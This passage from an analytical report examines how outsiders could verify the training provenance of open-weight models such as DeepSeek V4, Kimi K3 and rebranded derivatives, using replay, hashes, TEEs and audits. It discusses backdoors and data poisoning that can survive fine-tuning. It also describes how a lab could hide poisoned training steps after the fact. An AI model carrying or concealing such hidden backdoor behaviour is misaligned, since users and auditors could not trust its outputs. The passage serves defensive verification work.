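The January preprint did not give the cost of R1's post-training. The published version put it at $294,000, using 512 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, on top of the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported for V3. DeepSeek also added detail about the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety in response to the referees. Some people suspected that R1 had been trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but that V3's web data contained some text generated by them.

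These additions made the recipe easier to judge and repeat. They did little to support the provenance claim, because referees question a developer's account without rerunning the training. DeepSeek's answer about OpenAI remains unverified. It is still some evidence, because the company would lose credibility if someone proved it false, but the referees could not have done so from the manuscript.

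### How much larger these models are than Open-1B

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens times the number of weights that the model uses for each token. The large models here use only a small part of their weights at a time. V4-Pro, for example, sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, so it uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. Its pretraining therefore took about

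$$\frac{49 \times 33}{1.61 \times 0.4} \approx 2{,}500$$

times as much computation as Open-1B's. The table adds V4-Flash and Kimi K3's predecessor, using figures from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Computation, relative to Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 650 |
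| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 770 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 2,500 |

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so on the same amount of text it would need about twice as much computation as V4-Pro.

Replaying all of Open-1B's pretraining would cost about $42,000. V4-Pro's pretraining took 2,500 times as much computation, so replaying it with Gensyn's software would cost about $105 million. Most of that cost comes from making different kinds of chip produce the same results. If the replay ran at the speed of ordinary training software, it would cost nearer $15 million. Both estimates for V4-Pro are rough, because models with expert sub-networks are harder to run efficiently. Either amount is too much for volunteers, but a government or a large company could afford it.

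The lower figure may be within reach for V4, because DeepSeek has already done some of the necessary engineering. It wrote its own versions of the main training operations so that they add numbers in a fixed order. In one part of the model, many processing units used to add their results to a shared total as they finished, so the order varied. DeepSeek now gives each unit its own total and combines the totals in a set order. It also fixes in advance where each token's results go when several GPUs send work to the same expert. DeepSeek says the loss of speed is minimal. It made these changes so that faults would be easier to trace, but an outside auditor also needs a repeatable run.

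But an auditor would need much more than these operations. DeepSeek randomly rounds some of the numbers that its GPUs exchange up or down, so a replay needs the same random choices. When the loss suddenly jumped, DeepSeek's software rolled training back slightly and then temporarily used an older copy of the weights to choose experts. Without a log of every such event, even a replay done in good faith would soon diverge from the original. The auditor would probably also need the same type of chip.

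### What a lab can still do after release

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot can't go back and train their released models differently, but they could still open whatever records they kept.

| Evidence | Could the lab supply it after release? |
|---|---|
| Training data and code | Yes, if it kept the exact versions |
| Checkpoints, batch order and logs | Yes, if it saved them |
| Approximate replay of some stretches | Yes, from saved checkpoints |
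| Exact replay | Only if the run was repeatable and the lab kept the software, seeds and logs |
| Hashes published during training | No |
| Starting weights from a seed tied to the data | No, unless it used one at the time |
| A record signed by secure hardware | No |

The developers could have afforded to store training checkpoints. Open-1B's checkpoints take up about 10 bytes per weight. At that rate, each V4-Pro checkpoint would take up 16 terabytes. With batches of at most 94.4 million tokens, V4-Pro needed at least 350,000 training steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would produce about 350 of them, or 5,600 terabytes in total. Storing that much data costs little compared with training the model. An auditor with these checkpoints could replay one stretch of 1,000 steps for roughly $43,000 at ordinary training speed.

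A training record is weaker evidence if the lab first discloses it after training than if the lab committed to it during training. Suppose a lab trained on poisoned examples for some steps. Publishing a hash after every step would have forced it to decide at the time what to claim about that step. Without those hashes, a lab that opens its record a year later has had a year to search for innocent-looking batches that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. That search might succeed if the auditor has to allow for rounding differences. If the auditor can replay the steps exactly, the substitute batches would have to produce the same weights to the last bit, which is practically impossible.

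The lab could still make it harder for itself to deceive auditors by publishing a hash of all the records it has now. It could not then change those records without being detected once an auditor started asking questions, though the hash would not prove that the records were genuine.

### What a lab has to build in before training

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a record only of computation it runs itself, so loading finished weights into one would provide no evidence of how they were trained. A lab that wants a signed record of pretraining has to run its whole cluster inside TEEs from the first step.

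For existing models, a cheaper option is to repeat only the post-training inside TEEs, starting from the lab's released base model. At the 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured for other models, R1's $294,000 post-training would cost about $332,000. This would produce a new model with a signed chain from V3-Base onwards. Users who switched to it could rule out secret examples in its post-training, although any hidden behaviour in V3-Base might remain.

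Newer models would make this harder because their post-training has more parts. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions. Moonshot used nine teacher models for K3. The signed chain would have to include every specialist or teacher, because a fault in any of them could reach the final model, even through text that looks harmless.

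Like the programs that score a model's answers, the sandboxes K3 used during training would have to run inside the TEEs. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer where a model can run code. Moonshot created 51.2 million of them across training and evaluation.

Moonshot releases K3's weights at about four bits each, and it trained the model to account for this rounding from the first stage of post-training. This should make K3 less likely to repeat the problem with R1 1776, which the developer tested at one precision and users ran at another. But software that trains this way normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights and rounds it as needed. A record that ended with the precise copy would not match the file people download, so it must also include the final rounding.

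### Why labs withhold their data

Copyright is the most obvious reason not to publish training data, because publishing it makes lawsuits easier. Zingg and colleagues add that good proprietary data improves models, but its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it. They also mention ethical difficulties with publishing material from human annotators. A lab that wanted to publish all its training data might therefore have to use worse data.

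Competition is another reason to withhold training data. Moonshot attributes some of K3's efficiency to its data recipe, so the recipe is valuable. Rivals do use what these companies disclose. K3, for example, uses an improved version of DeepSeek's method for spreading work evenly among experts. DeepSeek and Moonshot accept that disclosing their architecture and software helps competitors. They are more protective of data, perhaps because a rival can use a good dataset immediately, without redesigning anything.

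Disputes over distillation give labs another reason to withhold their training data. In late July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling other developers' models without permission. @IT, summarising a RedMonk analysis, explains that model developers usually frame such complaints as breaches of their terms of service, because it is unclear how copyright law applies to models. Publishing its training data could help clear a lab that had not trained on a rival's outputs, but would expose one that had. Withholding the data is still poor evidence of guilt, since concerns about copyright and competition would be reason enough to do so.

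None of these motives involves planting a backdoor. A user should therefore become only slightly more suspicious when DeepSeek withholds its data, because nearly all honest labs in its position do the same.

### Would a confidential audit help?

A lab could keep its data from the public and its rivals but show it to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. This would solve much of the competition problem but less of the legal one, because a court might order the auditor to hand over its notes.

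If the auditor only reads what the lab provides, the audit establishes little. A dishonest lab would leave out the poisoned file, and the auditor would truthfully report that the rest looked clean. A useful audit would have to connect the data to the released weights:

1. The lab publishes hashes of its data, code, logs and checkpoints, and the last checkpoint has to match the file that users download.
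2. The auditor replays all of the post-training and a random sample of earlier stretches, chosen after the lab has published the hashes.
3. The replay runs on machines that the lab doesn't control. Rented GPUs with TEEs would help keep the data from the company that owns them.
4. The auditor searches the data, then publishes its findings with the hash of the weights they apply to.

Such an audit would be real evidence for the provenance claim, though a sample can miss a few false steps. It would be weaker evidence for the clean-input claim. If V4-Pro's pretraining data contained 250 poisoned documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, they would make up about one token in 79 million, and an auditor would be no better than the public at finding them.

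Post-training data is more manageable. R1's main set had about 800,000 examples. At five minutes each, which is optimistic for long chains of reasoning, 100 people could read them all in about 83 working days. Auditors could also investigate specific accusations. With the lab's records of where each example came from, they could test DeepSeek's statement about OpenAI's models much better than *Nature*'s referees could, although a lab might have deleted incriminating records.

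The public would then have to trust the auditor. An American user might not accept an auditor chosen by a Chinese lab, and the lab might not admit one chosen by the US government. Several auditors from different countries could examine the same hashed record independently. A false record would go unreported only if all of them missed the problem or agreed to hide it.

The labs currently have little commercial reason to agree to any of this. People who download the weights often pay the developer nothing, so they can't easily demand an audit.

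### Chinese base models in products with other names

Many people use these models without knowing it. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that an inspection of the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another model from the same programme, by the lab Abeja, is built on Qwen.

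A configuration file specifies how to load a model, including how many layers it has and how they fit together. On its own, it is strong evidence about the design but weaker evidence about the weights, since a company could copy V3's design and train it from scratch. Comparing Rakuten's weights with DeepSeek's would settle the question. If Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, most of its own should still be close to them, whereas independently trained weights would not be.

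Singapore's SEA-LION models, made for South-East Asian languages, are more open about their origin. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SEA-LION is also built on Qwen, and the developer, AI Singapore, calls one release Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. Anyone who downloads that release can see from its name that it came from Qwen and look up what researchers have found about Qwen.

In both cases the second developer can vouch only for its own work. Even if Rakuten published every Japanese document it used and AI Singapore trained inside a TEE, a backdoor from the original pretraining could remain. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor designed to withstand further training could survive the next developer's fine-tuning on programming tasks. Training in Japanese or Malay might disturb a coding backdoor even less.

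A new name also makes existing evidence harder to use. If someone found a trigger in DeepSeek V3, users of DeepSeek's own model would know to test for it, but a company running Rakuten AI 3.0 might not realise the warning applied to its model. Developers could prevent this by naming the base model and publishing its hash alongside their own model's, as CoSAI's signed manifests would allow.
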